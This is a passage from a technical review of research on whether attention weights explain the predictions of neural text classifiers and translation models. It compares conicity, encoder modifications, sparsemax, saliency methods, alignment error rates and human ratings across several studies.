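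The high correlations for question answering need a caveat, because the simple encoder performed much worse on that task. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues report that a similar encoder answered 42 per cent of bAbI questions with one supporting statement correctly, compared with 99 per cent for an LSTM. If Mary went to the kitchen and John went to the garden, an encoder that processes each word separately cannot link the kitchen to Mary. On SNLI, however, their encoder scored 75.4 per cent and the LSTM 78.2, so a failure to learn the task does not explain the better correlations for NLI.

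### Why similar vectors make the weights interchangeable

Mixing can also make a text's hidden vectors more similar to one another. To show how this affects the output, Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, like Sun and Lu, write the output as a sum in which each token's score is multiplied by its attention weight. A token's score is the output the model would give if that token had all the attention.

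Suppose a text has three tokens with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their scores are 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1. Their weighted sum, the output, is 2.00. Reversing the weights to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 changes it to only 2.07, and the probability of "positive" goes from 0.88 to 0.89. A heatmap of the weights would now highlight the last token instead of the first, even though the prediction has barely changed.

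If the scores are 4, 0 and −1, the original weights give an output of 3.1 and the reversed weights give −0.4. The probability of "positive" drops from 0.96 to 0.40, so the label changes. Both examples use the same original and reversed weights, and only the hidden vectors differ.

Tutek and Šnajder found that ordinary recurrent classifiers are closer to the first case. When they applied the final layer to each hidden vector separately, the resulting prediction probabilities averaged 0.89 on AG News and 0.71 on SST. In one SST sentence, the vectors of most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the full model.

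### Making the hidden vectors less alike

Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the vectors are with a quantity called conicity. For the *m* hidden vectors of a text, it is the average cosine between each vector and their mean:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\Big(h_i,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j\Big)$$

A conicity of 1 means that all the vectors point in the same direction. With an ordinary LSTM, conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 on the 14 datasets. Vectors with random directions had values between 0.02 and 0.30.

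They then changed the encoder in two ways. The Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new hidden vector the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier ones. If *ĥ*ₜ is the vector that an ordinary LSTM would produce and *h̄*ₜ is the sum of the previous hidden vectors, the new vector is:

$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t^{\top}\bar{h}_t}{\bar{h}_t^{\top}\bar{h}_t}\,\bar{h}_t$$

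The Diversity LSTM has the usual architecture, but its training objective includes a penalty for conicity. This is more flexible, since the model can keep some vectors similar if that improves its predictions enough. The penalty lowered conicity by 71 to 93 per cent. Accuracy stayed within about 8 per cent of the ordinary model's, with the largest relative loss on CNN, from 63.1 to 58.2 per cent.

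Permuting the attention weights changed the output considerably with both new encoders, but made little difference on "several datasets" with the ordinary LSTM. These results appear only as plots, so the size of the change for each kind of task is unclear.

The researchers also removed hidden vectors in order of attention weight until the prediction changed, as Serrano and Smith had done. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM kept its prediction until a large share of the vectors had been removed, whereas the new models changed theirs much sooner. In question answering, however, the ordinary LSTM also changed its answer quickly. It tended to put its attention weight on the answer itself, usually a span of the passage, and could not give the answer once that vector was missing. For the Quora question pairs, predictions changed later, which the researchers attribute to the need to consider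 the whole sentence.

For the single-sequence datasets, a separate model was trained to find a short set of words that was enough for the classifier's prediction. On SST, these words received 35 per cent of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 62 per cent in the Diversity LSTM. Attention to punctuation fell from 29 to 3 per cent on Yelp and from 23 to 3 per cent on Quora.

The permutation result partly follows from the design, since spreading the vectors apart makes their weighted sum more sensitive to the weights. Low conicity does not prove that the encoder has stopped mixing words, because each vector in the Orthogonal LSTM still depends on all the earlier ones, whose shared direction the encoder subtracts. The tests with sufficient words are better evidence, because they compare the weights with words selected by an independent procedure.

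### The gap between single texts and pairs

Mohankumar and colleagues also compared attention weights with gradients using Pearson correlation, which compares values instead of ranks. The order of the many unimportant words therefore affects it less than it affects Kendall's τ.

| Dataset | Kind of task | Conicity, LSTM | Conicity, Diversity LSTM | Correlation with gradients, LSTM | Correlation with gradients, Diversity LSTM |
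|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | single | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| IMDB | single | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Yelp | single | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Amazon | single | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Anaemia summaries | single | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Diabetes summaries | single | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Newsgroup posts | single | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Tweets about drug side effects | single | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
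| SNLI | pair | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Quora | pair | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| bAbI, one supporting statement | pair | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| bAbI, two supporting statements | pair | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| bAbI, three supporting statements | pair | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| CNN | pair | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The average correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.82 for single texts and from 0.41 to 0.69 for pairs, so the gap shrank from 0.23 to 0.13. With Integrated Gradients, the gap shrank from 0.35 to 0.19. Single texts had the higher average correlation in every comparison, the reverse of what Vashishth and colleagues claimed.

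Much of the narrowing comes from bAbI, and neither LSTM learned its harder problems well. On questions with two supporting statements, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.70, but both LSTMs answered only about 40 per cent correctly.

On SNLI, attention's correlation with gradients fell instead, from 0.58 to 0.51, and its correlation with Integrated Gradients fell from 0.38 to 0.26, even though conicity dropped from 0.56 to 0.12. This is possibly because separating the vectors doesn't show how the classifier uses a match between the two texts. Ghaeini and colleagues had found this limitation in their attention grids for NLI.

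Conicity also doesn't explain the differences between datasets, even though lowering it usually helps on a given dataset. With the ordinary LSTM, datasets with higher conicity tended to have higher correlations between attention and gradients, the opposite of what the encoder account predicts. The newsgroup posts had a conicity of 0.77 and a correlation of 0.72, while bAbI problems with three supporting statements had the lowest conicity and a correlation of 0.39.

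### Tying hidden vectors to their words

Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each hidden vector close to the word it stands for. They reasoned that nothing in text classification favors keeping information about individual words, so the encoder discards much of it. They studied bidirectional LSTMs on six single-sequence datasets, all with two labels.

Their "tying" method adds a penalty to the training objective for the distance between each hidden vector and the word's embedding *e*:

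$$L_{\mathrm{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i - e_i\rVert^2$$

*T* is the number of tokens and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version trains the encoder to predict masked words from their context, in addition to classifying the text. Two simpler versions append the embedding to the hidden vector or add the two together.

The table shows how many F1 points the models lost when the researchers permuted the weights after training. It also includes preliminary results for ordinary encoders with two and three LSTM layers, which probably mix the words more.

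| Dataset | Ordinary, 1 layer | Ordinary, 2 layers | Ordinary, 3 layers | Tied, 1 layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 14.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | 14.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 43.3 |

Tying made the classifiers depend far more on their attention weights and lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points on these datasets. Adding layers made them depend less on those weights. The task and query type were the same throughout, so neither can explain the differences.

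These results contradict the idea that permuting the attention weights of a single-text classifier is inherently harmless. However, the F1 losses are not directly comparable with the accuracy losses that Vashishth and colleagues reported for text pairs, because a model that labels every text negative has an F1 of 0 but would still be 50 per cent accurate on a balanced dataset. Another possible explanation for the small losses with three layers is that the deeper models learned almost uniform attention weights. Permuting such weights would change almost nothing, even if the hidden vectors were very different.

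Keeping information about the word was not enough to make permutation much more harmful. By Tutek and Šnajder's estimate, adding the embedding to the hidden vector preserved about as much of this information as tying did, but it changed the loss from permutation about as little as appending the embedding did. On IMDB, appending it raised that loss from 13.4 points to only 14.0. A likely reason is that the classifier can ignore the embedding and still use the mixed part of the vector.

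Tutek and Šnajder regard greater sensitivity to the weights as a sign that fewer alternative explanations fit the prediction. But they define a faithful explanation partly by which words a human reader would consider relevant, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility. They mention in a footnote that computing the query from the text worked as well as using a fixed one, but they give no figures, and it is unclear whether a computed query made the weights easier to interpret.

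### Five encoders on the same tasks

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) compared a wider range of encoders on five single-sequence datasets, with a fixed-query attention layer on top of each encoder. The encoders were an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler recurrent network), BERT, one that processed each word separately, and a convolutional one that combined each word with its neighbours.

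To test the explanations, they adapted Serrano and Smith's removal test by deleting the words from the text itself. They ranked the words either by attention weight or by the weight multiplied by its gradient. This product also reflects how the classifier uses the vector.

They then added a method called task-scaling, which gives every word in the vocabulary a learned score that does not depend on context. The model multiplies each hidden vector by this score *s* as well as by its attention weight:

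$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i}\, h_i$$

The table shows the average percentage of words that had to be deleted to change the label, before and after adding the simplest version of task-scaling. A lower percentage means a more faithful ranking.

| Encoder | By weight, before | By weight, after | By weight × gradient, before | By weight × gradient, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 41 | 43 | 17 | 15 |
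| Convolutional | 45 | 47 | 27 | 16 |
| LSTM | 56 | 48 | 44 | 20 |
| GRU | 57 | 45 | 43 | 16 |
| BERT | 59 | 46 | 52 | 29 |

Before task-scaling, the encoders that mix words least had the most faithful rankings and BERT had the least faithful, as the encoder account predicts. Mixing may not be the only cause, because BERT was also much more accurate on SST, and a better classifier may keep the right label after losing more words.

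Task-scaling removed most of the differences between encoders, apart from BERT, but mainly for the ranking that includes gradients. The raw weights (α) often became worse at identifying the most important word. Deleting the word with the highest weight changed 6.2 per cent of the LSTM's predictions before task-scaling and 4.8 per cent after it. This makes sense because the new score carries part of each word's importance, which a heatmap of α alone leaves out.

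### Sparse weights on mixed vectors

Some researchers had hoped to make attention easier to interpret by setting most of the weights to exactly zero. Softmax cannot do this, but an alternative called sparsemax can. It picks the set of weights *p* that is closest to the scores *z*, subject to the usual condition that the weights are not negative and add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p}\,\lVert p - z\rVert^2$$

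If the words in "The acting was superb" have attention scores of 0, 1, −1 and 3, softmax gives "superb" a weight of 0.83, while sparsemax gives it a weight of 1 and the other words 0. The sparsemax heatmap looks clearer, but the hidden vector for "superb" still contains information about the rest of the sentence.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested bidirectional LSTMs and small transformers on IMDB, SST and the newsgroup posts. They first measured how evenly words influence each hidden vector, on a scale from 0 (only one word) to 1 (all words equally). In the LSTM, the values were between 0.71 and 0.93 with softmax and between 0.68 and 0.91 with sparsemax, so sparse attention did little to reduce the mixing of words in the hidden vectors.

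They then calculated Kendall's τ between the weights and the gradient importance of both hidden vectors and input words. For hidden vectors in the LSTM, sparsemax raised τ from about 0.8 to at least 0.97 on all three datasets. This rise is almost automatic, since a vector with zero weight cannot affect the weighted sum. For input words, τ fell from 0.36 to 0.31 on IMDB, hardly changed on the newsgroup posts and rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST.

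The contrast between hidden vectors and words strongly supports the encoder account, and it helps explain why Serrano and Smith's less demanding question could have a more favourable answer than Jain and Wallace's. The evidence that sparsity makes explanations worse is weaker, given the result on SST. Meister and colleagues also cite work by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention helped explain predictions.

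More recent work limits which tokens exchange information by making attention sparse inside the encoder. A sparse layer on top of an ordinary encoder does not do this. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers on a toy problem, adding two-digit numbers. Both gave correct sums, but the ordinary one spread its attention widely. The sparse one first attended to the digits it had to add, then to the carried digit only when there was one. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have since used sparse training to make a trained language model's attention patterns easier to interpret, although this requires additional fine-tuning.

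### The same training method for both kinds of task

In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2020) kept the same encoder and changed how the model learns to use attention. They used Jain and Wallace's recurrent design on ten datasets for text classification, question answering and NLI. For single texts they used the fixed query, and for pairs they used the second text as the query.

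At each training step, their method finds the small change in the attention scores that would most increase the model's error, then trains the model to predict correctly despite it. If *g* is the gradient of the error with respect to the scores and ε limits the size of the change, the change is:

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

A second version builds the change from the differences between the words' scores, which encourages the model to distinguish important words from unimportant ones more clearly. It gave the best predictions on nine of the ten datasets, and its attention weights correlated more strongly with gradients on all ten. *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021) extended the method to unlabelled text and reported better agreement with the words people had marked as evidence.

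The correlations improved for single texts and pairs alike, so the weights can become better indicators of importance even with a fixed query. The method also complicates the use of permutation as a test. Kitada and Iyatomi train models to withstand small changes in attention, whereas Tutek and Šnajder want predictions to be sensitive to such changes, yet both groups report more interpretable weights. Because the changes in Kitada and Iyatomi's training are small, a model could withstand them but not a shuffle of all its attention weights.

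### Losses that the encoder does not explain

The encoder account does not easily explain the largest effect that Vashishth and colleagues found. Training with uniform weights reduced accuracy far more in their SNLI model than in their IMDB model, although both had recurrent encoders. The similarity of the hidden vectors does not seem to differ enough between the two datasets to explain this gap. In Mohankumar and colleagues' LSTMs, conicity, which measures that similarity, was 0.56 on SNLI, between the values for Yelp (0.53) and IMDB (0.69).

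A sentiment classifier can perform well without learned attention weights even when its encoder does not mix information across tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter's context-free network, which processes each token separately, lost little performance on IMDB when its attention weights were uniform.

For SNLI, the hypothesis's absence from the classifier's input remains the better explanation. Neely and colleagues' recurrent model also mixed information across words, but it hardly needed selective attention when its classifier received both texts.

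The architecture may affect how similar the hidden vectors become. If all the vectors of a premise were identical, every set of attention weights would produce the same weighted sum, and a model that receives the hypothesis only through the weights would get no information about it. Training such a model should therefore make the premise vectors less similar. Consistent with this, average conicity was lower for pairs (0.51) than for single texts (0.63), although it was also low for one set of single texts, the anaemia summaries (0.46).

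Testing this would require changing the encoder in a pair-sequence model whose classifier also receives the second text directly. Tutek and Šnajder, Chrysostomou and Aletras, and Meister and colleagues tested only single texts. Mohankumar and colleagues included pairs, as did Kitada and Iyatomi, but according to their published equations, the second text reaches the classifier only through the attention weights.

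## Translation: attention compared with word alignments

Translation is the strongest case for the claim that Vashishth and colleagues make. The decoder computes a new query for every output word, and uniform weights sharply lower translation scores even though both texts still reach the decoder. Researchers can also compare attention weights in translation with word alignments, in which bilingual annotators mark which words of a sentence correspond to which words of its translation. Bahdanau and colleagues presented their attention weights as a soft version of these alignments, with heatmaps in which words often lined up with their translations.

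### Alignment error rate

The usual measure of agreement is the alignment error rate (AER), which Och and Ney introduced in 2000. Annotators mark some links as sure and others as only possible. If *S* is the set of sure links, *P* is the set of all marked links, and *A* is the set that a method proposes, then:

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose a model translates "Der Mann hat geschlafen." as "The man slept." The annotators mark The–Der, man–Mann and slept–geschlafen as sure, and slept–hat as possible. If a method links the three English words to "Der", "Mann" and "hat", two of its links are sure and all three are in *P*, so the AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 17 per cent. Linking "slept" to the full stop raises the AER to 33 per cent, and linking it to "geschlafen" lowers it to 0.

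Researchers usually get links from attention by pairing each output word with the source word that has the highest weight, whether that weight is 0.3 or 0.9. They also usually force the model to produce the human translation, because the annotators' links apply only to that text.

Most of the studies below use the same 508 German–English sentence pairs from RWTH Aachen University, but their error rates are hard to compare. GIZA++, an alignment tool that predates neural translation, had an error rate of 31 per cent in one study and 21 per cent in another.

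### Mismatches in recurrent models

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with word alignments from fast-align, an automatic tool. The two matched well for most words but clearly differed for German–English. According to a later account, the highest attention weight could fall one word away from the right one. Koehn and Knowles concluded that attention arguably does not play the role that word alignment played in older translation systems.

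In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) compared attention weights with human alignments. They trained two German–English LSTM models that computed the query differently. The model that fed the result of the previous attention step back into the decoder had an AER of 37 per cent, not far from the 31 per cent of GIZA++. The model that did not had an AER of 60 per cent and translated less well. In both models, the query depends on the input, as Vashishth and colleagues require, so meeting this condition does not ensure that the weights match the alignments.

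On average, the better model put 54 per cent of its attention on the aligned source words. This share was 68 per cent when the model produced nouns and 49 per cent when it produced verbs. For verbs, much of the remaining attention went to adverbs (including negation), auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects.

Ghader and Monz argue that this is useful behaviour rather than an error. The model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, even though its attention to verbs matched the alignments less well. For verbs, how far the attention departed from the alignment also correlated little with how badly the model predicted the word. The argument is plausible, since the right English verb form can depend on a subject or auxiliary elsewhere in the German sentence. But they did not test it by altering the weights, and verbs might instead be easier to predict because the preceding English words narrow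 down the options.

### Saliency and the choice of output word

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, point out the more basic problem that a model computes its attention weights before it chooses the next word. For example, "Yesterday she sang" can become "Gestern sang sie" or "Sie sang gestern" in German. The first German word corresponds to "yesterday" in one translation and to "she" in the other, but the attention weights at that step are the same for both.

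They therefore used a gradient-based score that depends on the chosen word. If *e*ᵢ is the embedding of source word *i* and *p*(*t*) is the probability of output word *t*, the saliency of the source word is:

$$\psi(i, t) = \frac{\partial p(t)}{\partial e_i} \cdot e_i$$

The score can be negative, unlike an attention weight. In one example, the German word "nur" ("only") strongly lowered the probability of "should". An older gradient method that ignored the sign gave "nur" a high score for "should", although the human translation left "nur" out.

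Ding and colleagues also tested a smoothed version, which averages the saliency over 30 copies of the input, each with random noise added to its embeddings. The table shows the alignment error rate (AER), in per cent, when the model is forced to produce the human translation.

| Model | Languages | Attention | Saliency | Smoothed saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | German–English | 38.5 | 33.1 | 27.3 |
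| Convolutional | English–French | 23.8 | 25.2 | 21.2 |
| Convolutional | Romanian–English | 40.9 | 37.1 | 32.4 |
| LSTM | German–English | 42.8 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| LSTM | English–French | 33.7 | 41.1 | 27.2 |
| LSTM | Romanian–English | 47.1 | 54.2 | 40.4 |
| Transformer | German–English | 53.4 | 77.7 | 36.4 |
| Transformer | English–French | 48.1 | 69.1 | 29.7 |
| Transformer | Romanian–English | 51.6 | 74.6 | 41.2 |

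Smoothed saliency had a lower error rate than attention in every case, while smoothing the attention weights in the same way usually raised their error rate. The models had thus learned more about which words correspond than could be read from their attention weights. For German–English, smoothed saliency on the convolutional model did slightly better than fast-align (28.4), but GIZA++ was still the most accurate, at 21.0.

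Saliency's advantage over attention depends heavily on the smoothing. Without it, saliency was worse than attention in all the LSTMs and transformers. Ding and colleagues chose the amount of noise for the smoothing using the transformer and 30 German–English test sentences, but the same setting worked for the other models and languages.

They also let the models produce their own translations and used links from automatic tools as the reference. For German–English, smoothed saliency reduced the AER from 27.4 to 13.7 per cent in the convolutional model and from 50.2 to 26.6 per cent in the transformer.

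These error rates also count against an explanation based on the task alone. The German–English models all translated the same sentences, with queries from the decoder, yet the AER of their attention ranged from 38.5 to 53.4 per cent. Part of this range may be due to how attention was measured, because Ding and colleagues averaged the attention heads in the transformer's last layer.

### Weights and vector lengths

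Attention weights also do not reflect the length of the vectors they multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes replacing the weight α with the length of the weighted vector, ‖α*f*(*x*)‖, where *f*(*x*) is the token's vector after the attention head transforms it.

A token's attention weight can differ greatly from its contribution to the output. In BERT, the token that separates two passages often has a very large weight, but its transformed vector tends to be short when its weight is large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little. BERT also has shorter vectors for common words than for rare ones, but its attention weights do not follow this pattern.

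In translation, the word that attention focuses on also depends on the layer. Suppose the decoder has just produced "a" and is about to produce "student" from the German "ein Schüler". Kobayashi and colleagues found that attention in the early layers focused on "ein", which matches the word just produced, and attention in the later layers focused on "Schüler", which matches the next word.

*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) reports alignment error rates for a German–English transformer. When attention was aligned with the word the decoder was about to produce, the error rate was 47.7 per cent using weights alone and 41.4 per cent when vector lengths were included. When it was aligned with the word the decoder had just received, the rates were 29.8 and 25.0 per cent respectively.

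The attention weights with the lower error rates are less useful as explanations. The model already has the previous word when it computes these weights, so they cannot be the reason it chose that word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore based their analysis on the next word, even though this gave a higher error rate.

### How the prefix drives the next word

A decoder's next word also depends on the words it has already produced, called the target prefix. Ferrando and Costa-jussà give the example of "ladies and gentlemen" as a translation of the German "liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen". Once the decoder has produced "ladies and", the word "gentlemen" follows almost automatically. An annotator would still align "gentlemen" with a German word, but the decoder predicts it mainly because of the English word "ladies".

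To measure this, they added small amounts of random noise to the embeddings of the source words and recorded how much the probability of the output word *y*ₜ varied:

$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat{x}^n) - \bar{P}\right)^2$$

Here *x̂ⁿ* is the source with the *n*th sample of noise, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the prefix, and *P̄* is the average probability over all *N* samples. Adding noise to the prefix instead gives the prefix's contribution. The prefix contributed heavily to the prediction of "gentlemen", and the gradients pointed to "ladies".

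The attention weights for such words mostly fell on the source sentence's final punctuation mark or its end-of-sentence marker. These and similar cases accounted for 60.6 per cent of the alignment errors for the next word. As in BERT, at least one of these two tokens had a transformed vector close to zero. It was the punctuation mark in one of five training runs and the end-of-sentence marker in the other four.

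A transformer adds the output of this attention layer to the decoder's own vector, which contains information about the prefix. If most of the attention weight is on a nearly empty vector, the layer adds almost nothing from the source, and the prediction depends mainly on the prefix.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that these weights are alignment errors but still explain the model's behaviour, because they show when it relies on the prefix. Ignoring the weights on the final tokens and taking the next-highest ones reduced the AER from 47.7 to 39.3 per cent, so the model had often given some weight to the right source word as well.

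This conclusion needs some qualification, because a reader who sees only the heatmap might think that the model produced "gentlemen" by translating a full stop. The reader needs the vector lengths to see that the source contributed little, and gradients to find the English word that mattered, since this attention layer assigns no weights to the prefix. The direct evidence that the weights track the source's contribution consists largely of one worked example and statistics on word classes.

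The mechanism also blurs Vashishth and colleagues' distinction between gates and attention. They exempt translation from their gate argument, but in this model the weight on an empty vector controls how much of the source gets through, much as a gate would.

An alignment also describes how two sentences correspond, whereas an explanation describes how a particular model produced its output. If a model mistranslates a word because it relied on the wrong part of the source, a faithful explanation should point to that part, but AER would count this as an error.

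### Changing the weights for one word at a time

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested faithfulness directly by altering the attention weights of a German–English LSTM at a single step and checking whether it still produced the same word. They left the rest of the translation unchanged, so errors could not build up from one word to the next.

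In one case, the model produced "accessible" with most of its attention on the German equivalent, "verfügbar". It still produced "accessible" when the researchers removed all attention from "verfügbar" and put the most on "alle" ("all").

They separated function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words, which carry more of the meaning. The table shows the percentage of words that remained after each change.

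| Change to the weights | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted, with a different word on top | 33 | 6 |
| Uniform | 53 | 11 |
| Highest weight removed | 52 | 15 |
| Survived at least one of these three | 68 | 21 |
| All weights set to zero | 9 | 0 |
| Only the highest-weighted vector kept | 71 | 83 |
| Highest weight kept, the others made equal | 86 | 86 |

Function words made up 68 per cent of the output, so about 53 per cent of all words stayed the same under at least one of the first three changes. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. They note that the true share may be higher, because sets of weights they did not try might preserve more words.

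For content words, however, the results are fairly favourable to attention. Removing the highest weight changed 85 per cent of these words, and keeping only the vector with that weight preserved 83 per cent. In Serrano and Smith's classifiers, removing the sentence with the highest weight rarely changed the label, but a label is also harder to change than a word chosen from a vocabulary of up to 50,000.

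Many of the content words that survived seem to come from fixed phrases. "Course" survived 87 per cent of the time and "thank" 83 per cent, probably because the model had learned "of course" and "thank you". The marker that ends a translation survived 94 per cent of the time, so attention is a poor guide to why a model stopped too early and left part of the source untranslated.

*Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021) turns the test into a score. The score is the share of output words that change under all three alterations. For Czech–English, it was 78 per cent for content words and 33 per cent for function words. For German–English, it was 76 and 32 per cent.

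Their scores for individual word classes resemble the pattern that Ghader and Monz found with human alignments. The table compares the two and also gives the percentage of words for which more than half of the attention went to the final tokens in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's transformer. All figures are percentages for German–English.

| Word class | Attention on aligned words (Ghader and Monz) | Words that changed with the weights (Moradi and colleagues) | Words attending mostly to final tokens (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) |
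|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 73 | 84 | 7 |
| Nouns | 68 | 63 | 24 |
| Adjectives | 66 | 68 | 13 |
| Adverbs | 50 | 66 | 17 |
| Verbs | 49 | 47 | 12 |
| Prepositions | 47 | 30 | 49 |
| Determiners | 45 | 35 | 9 |
| Pronouns | 45 | 42 | 14 |
| Particles | 36 | 13 | 34 |

The word classes whose attention best matched the alignments also tended to depend most on the weights. The agreement between the first two columns is more convincing because the models and training data differed. Prepositions and particles fit the prefix-based account, since they had low scores and the attention for them often went to the final tokens, but determiners fit it less well. A heatmap may therefore explain the translation of a number much better than that of a preposition, even in the same sentence.

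Moradi and colleagues also trained models to score higher on their measure of faithfulness. They added a training penalty for giving the model's original word a high probability when the attention weights have changed. On German–English, this raised the score from 76 to 89 per cent for content words and from 32 to 86 per cent for function words. BLEU rose slightly, from 24.85 to 25.21. Making the weights sparser did not raise the faithfulness score.

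The improvement is hard to interpret because the training used the same three alterations as the test. The training made the decoder rely more on attention, even for words it could previously predict from the prefix. If a model's output changes whenever the attention weights change, the output depends on those weights, but this alone does not prove that the highlighted source word is the reason for the output.

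### The argument for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why researchers use attention as an explanation. They observe that the goal is usually to find the input words that matter most to a prediction, and that the intended user is usually a model developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one. Gradient and deletion methods exist for this purpose and take account of the whole computation from input words to output, whereas attention weights describe one point in the middle, after the encoder has mixed information from different words.

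They accept Vashishth and colleagues' point that text classification may have been the wrong task to study, but reply that saliency does better than attention even in translation, citing Ding and colleagues' alignments as evidence. They also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients when developers could use the gradients themselves.

Agreement with word alignments is limited evidence that a saliency method is faithful. Ding and colleagues advised against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods because annotators' links are often ambiguous. They recommended tasks with a clearer correct answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Moradi and colleagues (2021) follow Jacovi and Goldberg and reject alignment error rate (AER) as a test of faithfulness. A lower AER shows that saliency agrees better with annotators, which is a form of plausibility.

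The choice of saliency method also matters. In the German–English transformer, Ding and colleagues' unsmoothed gradient score had an AER of 77.7 per cent, worse than attention's 53.4. The version that beat attention needed 30 noisy copies of each input, whereas Bastings and Filippova argue that gradients are easy to obtain because they require only one line of code and one additional pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova do not endorse a particular method, and they acknowledge that some are unreliable and that deleting words can produce unnatural inputs. Neely and colleagues found that saliency methods often disagree with one another, which makes it harder to choose one.

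Their argument is stronger when a prediction depends on the prefix, the words the decoder has already produced. Developers can calculate gradients for those words, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did for "ladies" and "gentlemen". Attention over the source cannot identify prefix words, however closely it matches human alignments.

Bastings and Filippova do not object to studying what attention does inside a model, and they accept that attention may be a useful explanation for other users and purposes.

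### Later methods and large language models

Later work on attribution in translation takes the prefix into account. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes ALTI+, a method that Ferrando and others published in 2022. ALTI+ combines information from all layers of a multilingual transformer to estimate the contributions of the source and the prefix. Other researchers have used its scores to detect hallucinations, which are translations with no basis in the source.

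Many large language models have no separate encoder, which changes the comparison. The instructions, the source and the translation so far form a single sequence, and every attention head can put weight on any earlier part of it. Translation is then a single-sequence task in its input format, even though the model still has to relate two texts.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system of this kind that translates speech while the speaker is still talking, using attention to decide which words of a draft translation to accept. To find suitable heads, its designers had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini align the words of sample translations. They then tested every head of the translation model, Gemma, and for each language pair kept the eight whose highest weight most often fell on the aligned source word. Most of these heads were in a limited range of later layers.

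In a diagnostic test with 78 texts, 17 per cent of the attention for the drafted words went to the source and 81 per cent went to other parts of the prompt. A heatmap of the whole input would therefore show mostly instructions and earlier output. The alignment signal appears only after someone selects the heads and isolates the source words.

The system shows that attention in a current language model can contain usable alignments. But its designers chose the heads because they matched alignments, so the match is not independent evidence that attention explains the output. Testing whether it does would require changing these heads' attention weights and checking whether the translated words change accordingly.

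## Human judgements of attention

Annotators who align words for translation never see a model's attention weights. In other studies, people rated the weights directly, or researchers compared the weights with the words that readers marked as important or looked at longest. Vashishth and colleagues collected ratings as the last evidence for their claim.

### Ratings on IMDB and bAbI

IMDB represented single-sequence tasks and bAbI represented pair-sequence tasks. The sample for each dataset mixed 100 random examples with the model's own attention weights and 100 with permuted weights. Annotators decided whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. The table shows the results as percentages.

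| Dataset | Weights | Words relevant, prediction correct | Words relevant, prediction wrong | Words not relevant, prediction correct | Words not relevant, prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | original | 79.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| IMDB | permuted | 9.5 | 2.5 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
| bAbI | original | 97 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| bAbI | permuted | 9.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 63.5 |

With the original weights, the annotators considered the top words relevant in 84 per cent of the IMDB examples and 98.5 per cent of the bAbI examples. With permuted weights, the figures were 12 and 22 per cent.

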